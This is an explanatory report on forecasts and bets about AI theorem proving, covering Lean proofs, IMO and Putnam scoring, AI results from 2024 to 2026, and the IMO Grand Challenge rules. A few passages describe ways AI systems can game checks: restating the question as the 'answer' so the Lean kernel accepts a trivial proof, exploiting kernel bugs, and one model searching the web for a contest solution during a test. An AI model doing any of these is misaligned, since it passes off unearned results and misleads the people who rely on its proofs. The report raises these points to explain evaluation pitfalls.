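# Forecasts and bets on AI theorem proving, and how they turned out

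## What do you need to know to read these forecasts?

Automated theorem proving is the use of computer programs to find proofs of mathematical statements. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) traces the first attempts to Allen Newell and other AI pioneers in the 1950s. In 1976 mathematicians used a computer to finish the proof of the four colour theorem, which is about colouring maps so that no two neighbours match. Since about 2016 researchers, forecasters and gamblers have put dates and probabilities on what AI systems would do next: win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO); match the best students at the Putnam, North America's main undergraduate competition; rewrite major theorems in a form that a computer can check; and prove theorems that no human had proved. Many of these things have now happened, so anyone can compare the forecasts with the outcomes.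 Whether a forecast came true often depends on the kind of proof it was about and the exact wording of the question.

### Informal and formal proofs

An informal proof, meaning one in ordinary mathematical prose, can show in two sentences that the sum of two even whole numbers is even. An even number is twice some whole number, so the two numbers can be written as 2a and 2b. Their sum is 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), which is also twice a whole number.

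A human or AI reader has to judge whether that argument works. A formal proof is in a language that a computer can check step by step, and most of the work in this field uses Lean, a proof assistant, which combines such a language with a checker. In Lean the same claim and the same argument look like this:

```
theorem even_add_even (m n : Int)
    (hm : ∃ a : Int, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b : Int, n = 2 * b) :
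    ∃ c : Int, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

Everything before `:= by` is the statement. For integers m and n, if m = 2a and n = 2b for some integers a and b, then there is an integer c with m + n = 2c. (∃ means "there exists".) The last three lines are the proof. The first two get a and b from the assumptions, and the third uses a + b as the required c and checks the arithmetic with `omega`, a built-in procedure for simple integer equations. The proof would fail if the third line used a − b instead.

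Lean's kernel makes the final check of a proof, and it is deliberately small so that people have little code to trust. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, a proof that the kernel accepts follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. An accepted proof can still have gaps, because a Lean user can skip a step with the word `sorry` or add a new axiom, even a false one. A separate command lists every axiom a proof relies on, and a finished proof should show none beyond Lean's three standard ones.

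Readers of prose proofs have no such tool, and they miss errors. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, describes a recent case. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with some Lean code. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers that had no Lean code.

The kernel cannot guarantee that the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose the author of the theorem above had left out the last 2, so that the conclusion read m + n = c. The theorem would then be only that two even integers add up to some integer. The kernel would accept a proof of this, and the theorem would still be named `even_add_even`. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who believe they have proved something, warns that anyone can write a complicated statement, name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`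 and prove it without proving anything about the real Riemann hypothesis.

Somebody therefore has to read the statement. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written Lean proof of the actual Riemann hypothesis that ran to 17 million lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) separates the meaning of the statement from the validity of the proof. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. Volunteers confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement, then ran the proof through the official kernel and several independent checkers, so nobody had to read all 17 million lines to know that the theorem was true.

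The independent checkers are used because a kernel is software and can have bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) records a July 2026 fix for a bug that let a malicious program get a "proof" of any statement past the kernel. Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) describes a short spike in such discoveries that year, as AI models became good at finding bugs. Breitner, who wrote one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

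Formalization means rewriting known mathematics as formal statements and proofs. It is called autoformalization when an AI system does it. In a formal-to-formal contest, the AI system receives a problem already in formal language and must return a formal proof, so a person has usually translated the problem beforehand. Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues (2024) formalized 640 Putnam problems for such testing in *PUTNAMBENCH*. Each problem took them about 25 minutes in each formal language, and a second person spent about ten more minutes checking the result.

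### Contest scores

The IMO is an annual contest for school students. According to the IMO, contestants sit three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours a day. Each problem is worth up to 7 points, for a maximum of 42. Solutions must be complete proofs, but partial progress can earn partial credit. The host country provides markers from all over the world, who agree each score with the leaders of the contestant's team. A formal proof either passes the kernel or fails, so an AI system working in Lean will tend to get 7 or 0 on a problem unless judges decide to give points for part of a proof.

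No fixed score wins gold. Myers (2026), in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices*, sets out the rule. At most half of the contestants receive medals, unless two thirds of the Jury, which consists of the team leaders, vote to go higher, and the numbers of gold, silver and bronze medals must be roughly in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3. Gold therefore goes to something like one contestant in twelve. The Jury ranks everyone by total score and chooses where to draw the lines. Since 2015 it has done so from charts of medal numbers that leave out the corresponding scores, to make self-interested voting harder. An easy paper pushes the cutoff up and a hard one pulls it down, as the figures in the IMO's *Results* and, for 2026, in the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) bear out:

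| Year | Gold from | Silver from | Bronze from | What 28 points would earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 24 | 19 | 12 | Gold |
| 2022 | 34 | 29 | 23 | Bronze |
| 2023 | 32 | 25 | 18 | Silver |
| 2024 | 29 | 22 | 16 | Silver |
| 2025 | 35 | 28 | 19 | Silver |
| 2026 | 29 | 23 | 16 | Silver |

The score needed for gold at the IMO changes each year. Twenty-eight points, the equivalent of four perfect solutions, was comfortably gold in 2021 but missed even silver in 2022. In 2025, gold required the equivalent of exactly five perfect solutions. The cutoff depends on how hard the problems are and how well the student contestants do, so anyone who forecast "gold" for an AI system was also forecasting both. Because the IMO gives medals only to these students, the accurate term for an AI result is a "gold-medal score", meaning a score at or above that year's human cutoff for gold.

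The Putnam is a competition for undergraduates, with twelve problems worth 120 points in total, split across two three-hour sessions. It covers university subjects, such as analysis and abstract algebra, that the IMO leaves out. Of the 4,335 students who sat it in December 2025, the median student scored 2 and the average was about 10, according to the MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026). The best score was 110. There is no gold medal, but the top scorers, five of them in 2025, are named Putnam Fellows. Forecasts usually refer to the best contestants. It matters a great deal which students a forecast uses for comparison, because beating the median student in 2025 took only 3 points, while beating the best would have taken 111.

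### The forms a forecast takes

The plainest forecast is a probability by a date, such as a 30% chance that an AI system reaches a gold-medal score by the end of 2027. (That example and the other unattributed ones below are invented.)

Other forecasters give a median date, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. A forecaster whose median is 2030 is not promising that the event will happen that year, and a careful one also gives a range. If a range of 2026 to 2045 covers the middle 80% of the probability, the forecaster sees a 10% chance that the event comes before 2026 and a 10% chance that it comes after 2045. If the event comes in 2027, the median was three years too late, but the date is within the range. People who quote forecasts tend to give only the median.

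In a prediction market, people trade a contract that pays, say, one dollar if an event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. Someone who thinks the chance is 90% gains on average by buying at 70 cents. Buying pushes the price up, so it tends to settle near the traders' combined estimate. The price is only a rough guide, particularly when few people trade or when their money would be tied up for years. On Manifold, where people trade mostly in play money, the market *What will be the cutoff for gold in IMO 2026?* showed 83% for a cutoff between 28 and 34, 9% for 21 to 27 and 7% for 35 or more, and the cutoff was 29.

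You can also work out a median from several prices. In Manifold's *How many points above the gold cutoff will the best 2026 IMO system score*, traders put 90% on the best AI system reaching the cutoff, 76% on it beating the cutoff by at least 3 points, and 54% on at least 12 points. Since that last figure is above 50%, their median was a margin of at least 12 points.

A survey aggregate combines the answers of many people, usually experts, into one number. Suppose five experts give 2026, 2028, 2030, 2045 and 2100 as their median dates. The median of those answers is 2030, but the mean is about 2046 because a single very late answer raises it. Most surveys report medians for this reason. A median of medians still hides disagreement. The headline "experts expect it in 2030" would poorly describe a group whose answers ranged from 2026 to 2100.

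### Resolution criteria

Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether a forecast or bet came true. The cutoff market needed only one line, which was to take the figure on the official IMO website after the contest, but questions about AI can rarely be settled that simply.

Suppose two questions are both titled "Will an AI win IMO gold by the end of 2025?" but have different rules. The first counts any system whose written solutions get a gold-medal score from qualified graders. The second requires the system to produce Lean proofs within the human time limit, and its developer must have released it to the public before the contest. If a company announces that its private model reached the gold cutoff with solutions written in prose, the answer is yes to the first question and no to the second. Forecasters on the two questions can therefore give opposite answers and both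 be right.

Real questions that sound alike can also have different conditions. In July 2025, AI companies announced gold-medal scores at that year's IMO. At some point after that contest, Manifold still showed only a 22% chance that a "publicly-available" large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, would achieve gold before 2026. Manifold's question about the 2026 margin used rules from an earlier market, which required a system to be final before the competition began and to work within four and a half hours for each set of problems. The IMO Grand Challenge, a 2019 proposal for an AI that would win gold in Lean, had its own conditions.

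Even the wording of a single problem can change what counts as success. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that roughly 60% of Putnam problems ask for an answer, such as a number or a set of functions, as well as a proof that the answer is right. Some earlier collections wrote the answer into the formal statement, so the AI system only had to find the proof. Finding the answer can be most of the difficulty, so Tsoukalas and colleagues kept it separate from the problem statement and could set the problem with or without it. A report that a system solved a Putnam problem in Lean can therefore mean that it found the answer and proved it, or only that it proved an answer it was given.

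The criteria also have to specify who marks the solutions, how much time and computing power the system may use, and whether it must be an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Another necessary detail is whether a proof must only be found by the deadline or also checked by then. For a bet with a year-end deadline, a system might find a proof in December that experts don't finish checking until January.

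### Scoring a forecast

A forecast such as 10% or 50% is not simply right or wrong, so logarithmic scoring measures how wrong it was. A forecaster who gave probability p to what actually happened receives a penalty of log₂(1/p) bits. The penalty is zero if the forecaster was certain of the right outcome, and it grows by one bit each time p is halved.

Suppose Ana gives a 50% chance that an AI will earn a gold-medal score by some date, and Ben gives 10%. If it happens, Ana loses log₂(2) = 1 bit and Ben loses log₂(10), about 3.3 bits. The gap of 2.3 bits is log₂(5), because Ana gave the outcome five times the probability Ben did. If it does not happen, Ana again loses 1 bit, while Ben, who gave this outcome 90%, loses log₂(1/0.9), about 0.15 bits.

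One outcome is little evidence of whether Ana or Ben is the better forecaster. Suppose they give the same two probabilities on ten unrelated questions. If one of the ten events happens, Ana loses 10 bits in total and Ben about 4.7. Ana's loss is still 10 bits if more events happen, but Ben's rises to about 11 with three events and over 17 with five. The rule's main attraction is that forecasters lose least, on average, by stating the probability they believe. It penalizes overconfidence heavily. A forecaster who gives a probability of 1% to something that then happens loses 6.6 bits, and one who gives it zero loses infinitely many.

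The method has limits with predictions about AI. It needs a probability for what happened. Someone who gave only a median date of 2030 has not given a probability for the event happening in 2026, so we can say only that the median was four years late. The ten questions in the example also had to be unrelated. One strong model can settle ten questions about AI at the same summer's olympiad, so a forecaster who does badly on all ten may have made only one mistake.

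## How did AI systems score at the olympiads of 2024, 2025 and 2026?

In 2024 two AI systems from Google DeepMind together scored 28 points at the IMO, one short of gold. In 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35, exactly the gold cutoff. In 2026 several systems scored the full 42. Most olympiad forecasts are judged by these results, but the systems worked under very different conditions. The table lists the main ones, with a dash where there is no firm information.

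| Year and system | Score | Solved in full | Proofs | Time | Graded by | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | 28 | 1, 2, 4, 6 | Formal | Seconds to three days per problem | Two mathematicians, by IMO rules | No |
| 2025: experimental model (OpenAI) | 35 | 1–5 | Informal | Two 4.5-hour sessions | Three former IMO medalists, for OpenAI | No |
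| 2025: Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | 35 | 1–5 | Informal | Within the 4.5-hour limit | IMO coordinators | No |
| 2025: Seed-Prover (ByteDance) | 30 | Four, and a fifth later | Formal | About three days | IMO coordinators | No |
| 2025: Aristotle (Harmonic) | No official score | 1–5 | Formal | — | Proof-checking software | No |
| November 2025: DeepSeekMath-V2 (DeepSeek) | No official score | 1–5 | Informal | Months after the contest | DeepSeek | Yes |
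| 2026: dots-note-3.0 (RedNote) | 42 | All | Informal | By a deadline after each exam day | IMO graders | A related version, in August |
| 2026: Celia (Huawei) | 42 | All | — | — | — | — |
| 2026: Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 42 | All | Informal | Limit on output length | Three AI models, then human experts | No |
| 2026: AxiomProver (Axiom Math) | 42 | All | Formal | — | Private test | — |
| 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 42 in both of two outside tests | All | Informal | — | Private test; AI models | No |
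| 2026: Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 42 and 41 in the same two tests | All; all but 3 | Informal | — | Private test; AI models | No |
| 2026: Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 42 and 35 in the same two tests | All; 1, 3, 4, 5 | Informal | — | Private test; AI models | — |
| 2026: DeepSeek V4 Flash (DeepSeek) | 30 | 1, 4, 5 | Informal | — | AI models | Yes |

### 2024: four problems in formal language

AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean by pairing a language model with AlphaZero, a learning method that had earlier taught itself chess, shogi and Go. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), another model first translated about a million problems from prose into formal statements. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove these statements and learned from every proof that Lean accepted. It kept training during the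 contest, generating variations of the contest problems and learning from its proofs of them until it found a full solution.

AlphaGeometry 2 solved problem 4, the geometry problem, within 19 seconds of receiving it in formal language. It combines a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that derives consequences by fixed rules. The system added one point to the diagram, which created the pairs of similar triangles that the proof needed.

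AlphaProof solved two algebra problems, 1 and 6, and one number theory problem, 2. Only five students solved problem 6, the hardest of the year. AlphaProof had to find the answers to its three problems as well as prove them. The two problems it missed, 3 and 5, were in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things.

The conditions were easier than a student's. People translated the problems into formal language by hand, and the slowest solution took three days, while students get nine hours for all six problems. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's problem selection committee, scored the four solutions under the IMO's rules and gave them all full marks.

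The score was one point short of gold. A student could make up that point with part marks, but AlphaProof worked in Lean and would in practice have needed a fifth complete solution. Google DeepMind also tried a system based on Gemini, its general language model, on the same problems. It worked in prose, so the problems did not have to be translated into Lean. The company gave no score and wrote only that the results "showed great promise".

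### 2025: gold-medal scores in prose

Both 35-point results in July 2025 came from systems that read the problems and wrote the proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI's Alexander Wei, whose announcement appears in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, said the company's model worked under the same time limits as the students, without tools or internet access. Three former IMO medalists graded the proofs for OpenAI. The model was experimental, and OpenAI had not built it for the olympiad. Noam Brown, also of OpenAI, wrote in a thread quoted by the software developer Willison that it was a general reasoning model with new techniques for tasks whose results are hard to check.

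Google DeepMind prepared its model more specifically. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes extra training on theorem-proving data, access to a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and some general hints on how to approach IMO questions. In Deep Think mode, Gemini explores several approaches at once and can combine them before it answers. It produced its proofs within the 4.5-hour limit, with no translation step.

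Both systems solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6, which was again combinatorics. The task was to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 by 2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. Both systems scored 35, exactly the gold-medal cutoff, so losing one mark on any of the other five problems would have meant a silver-medal score.

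The IMO's involvement also differed. Its coordinators, who mark the students' work, graded Google DeepMind's solutions. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed the 35 points and called the solutions "astonishing in many respects". *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post about that year's contest, objects to the phrase "officially graded", arguing that consulting a few individual coordinators is different from grading through channels that all the official personnel endorse. Dolinar's statement is good evidence that the proofs were right, but much weaker evidence about how the model produced them, because the IMO's review, as Luong and Lockhart note, covered only the answers, not the system, its processes or the underlying model. The only evidence that the model kept to the time limit and had no human help is therefore the company's own statement, as it is for OpenAI.

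The public could not use either model during the contest. Google DeepMind planned to give a version to trusted testers, including mathematicians, and then to subscribers to its most expensive plan. OpenAI did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months, according to The Express Tribune. Models that were already public did much worse. MathArena, which tests models on new competition problems, ran several of them on the 2025 paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, averaging about 13 points, below the bronze cutoff of 19. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* assesses it more favorably, noting that it solved one of the harder problems when the best of four attempts was counted. Still, 13 points is a clear miss for a forecast about "publicly available" models.

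### 2025: Lean provers and an open-weight model

Two other companies reported 2025 results with formal proofs. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, entered Seed-Prover, which works in Lean and has a companion program for geometry. In about three days, it fully solved four problems and partly solved a fifth. ByteDance reported that the IMO had certified a score of 30, in the silver range. Four full solutions are worth 28 points, so the partial one must have earned two. Seed-Prover finished the fifth problem after the contest, which would have raised its score to 35.

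Harmonic, an American startup, announced on July 28 that its system Aristotle had solved the same five problems as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Aristotle can draft a proof in prose and run code to look for an answer, but Harmonic counts a problem as solved only if the result is a Lean proof with no skipped steps. A separate program handles geometry, and its solutions must also pass a machine check. Five complete solutions would be worth 35 points, but Harmonic's result has no IMO score and does not show that Aristotle could have finished within the students' sessions.

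Results like these are hard to compare unless all the systems start from the same formal problems. Myers (2025), in *IMO 2025 problem statements*, posted unofficial Lean versions on July 16 and noted that all five non-geometry problems ask the contestant to determine something. Translations of such problems can differ in how much of the answer they give away. Myers argued that if several developers reported formal-to-formal results on different translations, they would deserve criticism for avoiding comparison.

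The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2 in November 2025. The model writes proofs in prose, then checks and revises them, and DeepSeek reported that it had solved five of the six 2025 problems. The problems and their solutions had been public for four months, so this score is weaker evidence of olympiad ability than one from the week of the contest. DeepSeek put the model on Hugging Face and GitHub, making it the first model with a reported gold-medal score that anyone could download and run on their own hardware. The Independent reported that OpenAI had still not released its own gold-level model by then.

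### 2026: perfect scores

The 2026 contest took place in Shanghai on July 15 and 16. Seven of the 666 contestants scored 42. A week later RedNote, the social media company known in Chinese as Xiaohongshu, announced that its model dots-note-3.0 had also scored 42.

This result has the best-documented official grading of the year. According to the Chinese portal NetEase's (网易) *小红书大模型IMO满分夺金，第三题解法让冠军选手直呼优雅* (2026), the AI teams received each day's problems only after the students had finished. The model read the problems in English and wrote the proofs, while staff only kept the system running. The team had to submit a PDF by a deadline, and IMO graders from several countries marked it by the normal standard. Neither that article nor the Agence France-Presse report in GMA News, *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, gives the time allowed, which is needed to judge a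 forecast that requires the students' limit of 4.5 hours per session.

The model did not use Lean. 机器之心's *AI首次拿下IMO官方满分金牌，背后藏着一套自我纠错机制* (2026) describes a three-step loop, with Python available for calculations. The model drafts several candidate proofs, looks for gaps, then rewrites the proofs and merges the best parts. It can repeat the loop many times before submitting. Problem 3 was again in combinatorics, a two-player game over lengths of wood. Contestants tend to treat it as a question of whether a network is connected. The model instead chose pieces whose lengths shrink by multiples, and proved by induction that the player's total loss stays below the same limit however the opponent cuts.

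RedNote had not yet released the model at the time of the contest. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported on July 22 that the model was still in beta and that the company promised to open-source it soon. On August 14 RedNote released dots3-note preview, which *全球首个IMO满分AI，正在研究怎么帮你搞装修、办婚礼* (字母榜, 2026) describes as a model from the same series. *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (DataNorth, 2026) points out that the score of 42 came from a separate branch of the model, running inside custom software that managed the repeated drafting and checking, so people who download the preview do not get the system that earned that score.

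Huawei announced a perfect score for its system Celia in the same week. Celia's 42 is best treated as the company's own figure, because the evidence for official grading is weaker. GMA News attributes the score to Huawei and mentions only RedNote as having submitted its solutions to the IMO's organizers. RedNote also described its own result as the first perfect score for a large language model under official judging.

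Anthropic did not enter the contest but tested Claude Opus 5 on the problems afterwards. The model had no tools and no software to organize repeated attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports four independent solutions to each problem, 24 in all, and a panel of three AI models judged every one correct. Human experts then graded one solution per problem, which Anthropic had specified in advance, and gave each 7 points. Anthropic chose the graders, and one solution needed a second run because the first exceeded the limit on output length. Even so, 24 correct solutions out of 24 are stronger evidence of reliability than one perfect set of six.

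Outsiders also ran tests. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3 and AxiomProver, which writes its proofs in Lean. According to GMA News, Das reported 42 for all four. Cline, a company that makes an AI coding tool, tested the first three as well. Its *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026) also reports 42 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Claude Fable 5 lost a point on problem 3 and Kimi K3 scored only 35. In Cline's test, two AI models graded the proofs with the systems' names hidden, and a third settled disagreements.

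Cline also tested models with open weights. The cheapest to reach the gold cutoff was DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored 30 points, one above the cutoff, for about 12 cents. It solved three problems and got its other nine points from partial credit on the remaining three, so a slightly stricter grader would have put it in the silver range. Cline ran each model several times and kept its best score on each problem, whereas a student hands in one script. The 12 cents excludes the cost of the other attempts.

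The 2026 scores alone don't show whether a forecast came true if it required the model to be public or final before the contest. RedNote's model was not public, and Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 5 on July 24, eight days after the contest's second paper. By then Anthropic was describing Claude Fable 5 as its most capable model on general release. Das was able to use all four systems within days of the contest, so some may well have been available before it began.

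## Has any system met the rules of the IMO Grand Challenge?

On the public evidence, no system has met the rules. The challenge asked for an open-source AI, released before the contest, that would earn a gold-medal score with proofs in Lean. The systems that reached gold-medal scores in 2025 and 2026 wrote their proofs in prose, had no known open-source release before the contest, or both.

### The proposed rules

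Daniel Selsam, a computer scientist who worked on the current version of Lean, created the challenge in 2019. Its committee included the mathematician Kevin Buzzard. On the challenge's web page, the organizers called the olympiad perhaps the world's most celebrated mental competition and set the goal of building an AI that could win a gold medal.

The IMO Grand Challenge was proposed as a formal-to-formal contest, with both problems and proofs in Lean, "to remove ambiguity about the scoring rules". Joseph Myers explained the ambiguity in *Current status?* (Lacker, 2020), a thread on Lean's online forum that ran for three years. IMO markers rely on unpublished mark schemes and a shared understanding of when vague prose counts as a complete solution. Outsiders cannot easily check their scores, but anyone can check a Lean proof by running the kernel.

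Each proof had to pass the kernel within 10 minutes, roughly the time a human judge spends on a student's solution. This limit excludes valid proofs that consist of an enormous calculation. The AI could not earn partial credit, so nobody would have to decide what an unfinished Lean proof was worth. This made gold harder to reach, because a system could score only 7 or 0 on each problem. It would have needed four complete solutions in 2021 and five in every year from 2022 to 2026, including the two years when the cutoff was 29.

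The AI would get the same time as the students, 4.5 hours for each set of three problems. If it could search for days, comparing it with students would mean little. The organizers set no limit on computing power, so a rich developer could still make up for the short session by running thousands of machines at once.

The last group of rules concerned reproducibility. The system had to be open source, public before the first day of the IMO and easy for others to run. Advance release stops a developer from adjusting the system after seeing the problems, and it lets outsiders check that nobody helped it. The system also was not allowed to use the internet, where solutions appear soon after the exam. In July 2025 Ralph Furman tested public models on that year's problems and reported, in a thread started by Myers, that the Grok 4 app searched the web for the problem and its solution.

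The organizers described all of this as "only a preliminary proposal". Myers, who was not on the committee, wanted two safeguards that are not among the proposed rules. Entrants would declare in advance that they were taking part, so that they could not announce only their good results, and independent people would agree beforehand that the Lean problems matched the originals.

The committee never finished the job. In July 2021 Selsam wrote in *IMO 2021* (Myers, 2021) that AI would not be ready that year but that the challenge was still one of the group's main long-term projects. Two years later Buzzard confirmed in Lacker's thread that the committee had done nothing "in years". That month Yutaka Nagashima, who builds automated provers, asked about entering the 2024 contest with a different proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL, and personally translating the problems after the exam. Buzzard answered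 that "anything goes right now". Nagashima wanted to translate the problems because the phrasing of a formal problem can greatly change how hard it is to find a proof, but that is also a good reason for someone other than the entrant to do it.

### Problems that ask for an answer

The hardest question the committee left open was how to handle problems that ask for a value or a set. The kernel checks a proof of a fixed statement, but the full statement of these problems depends on an answer the contestant must find.

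Problems that ask for an answer are difficult to state fairly in Lean, even when they are much easier than any at the IMO. For example, a problem might ask for all integers whose square is 4. If the Lean statement is "the solutions are exactly 2 and −2", it includes the answer, and the AI only has to prove it. Myers calls this "easy mode". Asking for a proof that a solution exists doesn't work either because, as Buzzard pointed out, its existence may be obvious when finding it is the only hard part.

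The standard mode that Myers recommends in *IMO Lean formalization conventions* leaves the answer blank. In that format the toy problem looks like this:

```
def answer : Set ℤ := sorry

theorem result : {n : ℤ | n ^ 2 = 4} = answer := by
  sorry
```

The AI has to replace both uses of `sorry`. A proper solution defines `answer` as {-2, 2} and proves that the two sets are equal. But an AI could define `answer` as {n : ℤ | n ^ 2 = 4}, which only repeats the question. The proof is then just `rfl`, meaning that both sides are the same by definition, and the kernel accepts it.

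A program could easily spot the trick in this case, but there is no general test of whether a complicated expression really counts as an answer, so Myers's conventions require a person to read it. *Compfiles*, a catalog of competition problems in Lean, includes a solution checker that its developers hoped could grade the Grand Challenge. The checker prints the AI's answer for a person to judge. The contest therefore still needs a small amount of human marking, although it was designed to need none.

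Some people on the forum thought the concern was excessive. Miroslav Olšák suggested just putting the answer in the statement, since the proof is the main part of any IMO problem. Myers would accept that as long as developers said clearly that they had solved the easy version. Morrison, a mathematician in the same discussion, thought complaints about AI teams' IMO claims were justified but hard to make when nobody had specified the standard. The missing standard mattered because all three problems that AlphaProof solved in 2024 asked for an answer as well as a proof, as did every problem outside geometry in 2025.

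### The case for shared Lean statements

In January 2025, *Suggested formalization conventions* (Myers, 2025) proposed that all entrants in a given year use the same Lean translation of the problems, written to conventions agreed in advance. If each developer writes its own translation, some of the difference in their scores may come from the translations, and nobody can tell how much.

It is easy to make small mistakes when translating a problem into Lean. In Lean's natural numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0 because there are no negative numbers, and any number divided by zero is also 0. A translator who overlooks this can easily state a different problem. The original text can also be wrong. David Renshaw noticed that the IMO's website omits a word from problem 5 of 1971, which asks for a proof that a certain finite set exists. The paper that students received said "non-empty", and without that word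 the empty set is a trivial solution.

The IMO seems to have been willing to help. Noam Brown of OpenAI said in July 2025 that the organizers had offered Lean versions of the problems immediately after the contest, and that OpenAI had declined because it did not plan to use Lean. Myers recalled that the chief coordinator, who runs the marking, had also asked about preparing them. A few days later it turned out that the AI teams involved wanted the problems only in English.

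Two companies then announced Lean results based on their own translations. In *Harmonic* (Meiburg, 2025), a forum thread about the company's livestream, Myers asked why Harmonic had not used a common version, as Myers had also asked ByteDance. Tudor Achim, Harmonic's chief executive, replied that there had been no official AI competition and so no official Lean problems, and suggested that the IMO organize them the following year.

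Google has since published its own collection, *The formal-imo benchmark*, partly adapted from earlier ones. Myers (2025) pointed out in *formal-imo (discussion)* that the benchmark's entry for problem 3 of 2012, a guessing game against a liar, had only a placeholder instead of a statement. Myers's own collection is more careful, but it is one person's suggestion and has no official standing.

### The systems against the rules

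The table shows which of the proposed rules each leading system met. It omits the 10-minute checking limit, for which there are no comparable figures. A dash means there is no firm information.

| System | Lean problem in, Lean proof out | Enough full solutions for gold | Students' time limit | No internet | Open source and public beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | Three of four solutions | No | No | — | No |
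| OpenAI's experimental model, 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gemini Deep Think, 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | — | No |
| Seed-Prover, 2025 | Yes, apart from geometry | Not until after the contest | No | — | No |
| Aristotle, 2025 | Yes, apart from geometry | Yes, if some unusual steps count | — | — | No |
| dots-note-3.0, 2026 | No | Yes | — | — | No |
| Claude Opus 5, 2026 | No | Yes | — | Yes | No |
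| AxiomProver, 2026 | Prose problem in, Lean proof out | Yes | — | — | No known release |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, 2026 | No | No | — | — | Open weights, date not established |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 also wrote in prose in 2026, so they fail the first test. Huawei has not said enough about Celia for anyone to check it against any of the rules.

The 2024 result looks weaker under these rules than under the IMO's. AlphaGeometry 2 solved its problem outside Lean, as Buzzard noted in *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024). That leaves three solutions worth 21 points, a bronze-medal score that year, and the system ran far over the time limit. But it did find the answers itself, and Buzzard wrote that otherwise "I would have been ripping the claim to shreds".

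Google DeepMind reported that AlphaProof trained during the contest, which the proposed rules do not clearly forbid. A system released in advance could do the same if the training were part of the program and finished within the session.

Aristotle's 2025 proofs raised two questions that the rules do not cover. The first was whether the AI had found the missing answers itself. Achim explained that a separate system had proposed them and that the Lean prover had received only the final answer, without any reasoning. The AI did find its own answers if the two systems count as one. But the mathematician Emily Riehl asked whether the separate system had written the complete Lean statements or people had typed in its answers, and how long the whole process had taken. Achim did not answer her in the thread, where his only later post was about the product's release.

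The other question was whether the kernel had checked everything. The proofs of problems 3 and 4 used `native_decide`, a command that runs a compiled program and accepts its result without a kernel check. This adds an axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. Myers argued that a solution is informal if a person has to review such steps. Morrison reviewed them and thought they were correct, and some were trivial. According to Meiburg, who works at Harmonic, the single use in problem 3 checked that 8 contains three factors of 2.

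The strictest reading also excludes the geometry problem, leaving only problems 1 and 5, for 14 points. That seems a harsh way to judge the mathematics. Achim said Aristotle could run without `native_decide` and lose little performance, so a version of the system might well have satisfied the kernel rule. It would still have failed the release rule, because Harmonic was inviting people to sign up and try Aristotle but had not published the system before the exam.

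AxiomProver, which scored 42 in Lean, is the best candidate from 2026, but it does not exactly fit the formal-to-formal format. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that researchers give it a problem in ordinary language and it translates the problem into Lean before looking for a proof. People don't have to do the translation, but someone has to check that the system proved the right statement. There is also no published time for its IMO solutions. At the Putnam in December 2025, it solved all twelve problems but only eight within the exam time, according to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026).

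Axiom released its Putnam proofs, but there is no sign that it open-sourced the prover before the 2026 IMO. The investor Deedy Das tested it, but access for one outsider would not meet the rule, even if it began before the contest. So no leading 2026 system is known to have been both formal and public in advance.

DeepSeek V4 Flash has open weights, but the organizers asked for open source, which would ordinarily include the code. It also wrote in prose. It scored 30 points, but without partial credit it would have scored 21, eight short of gold.

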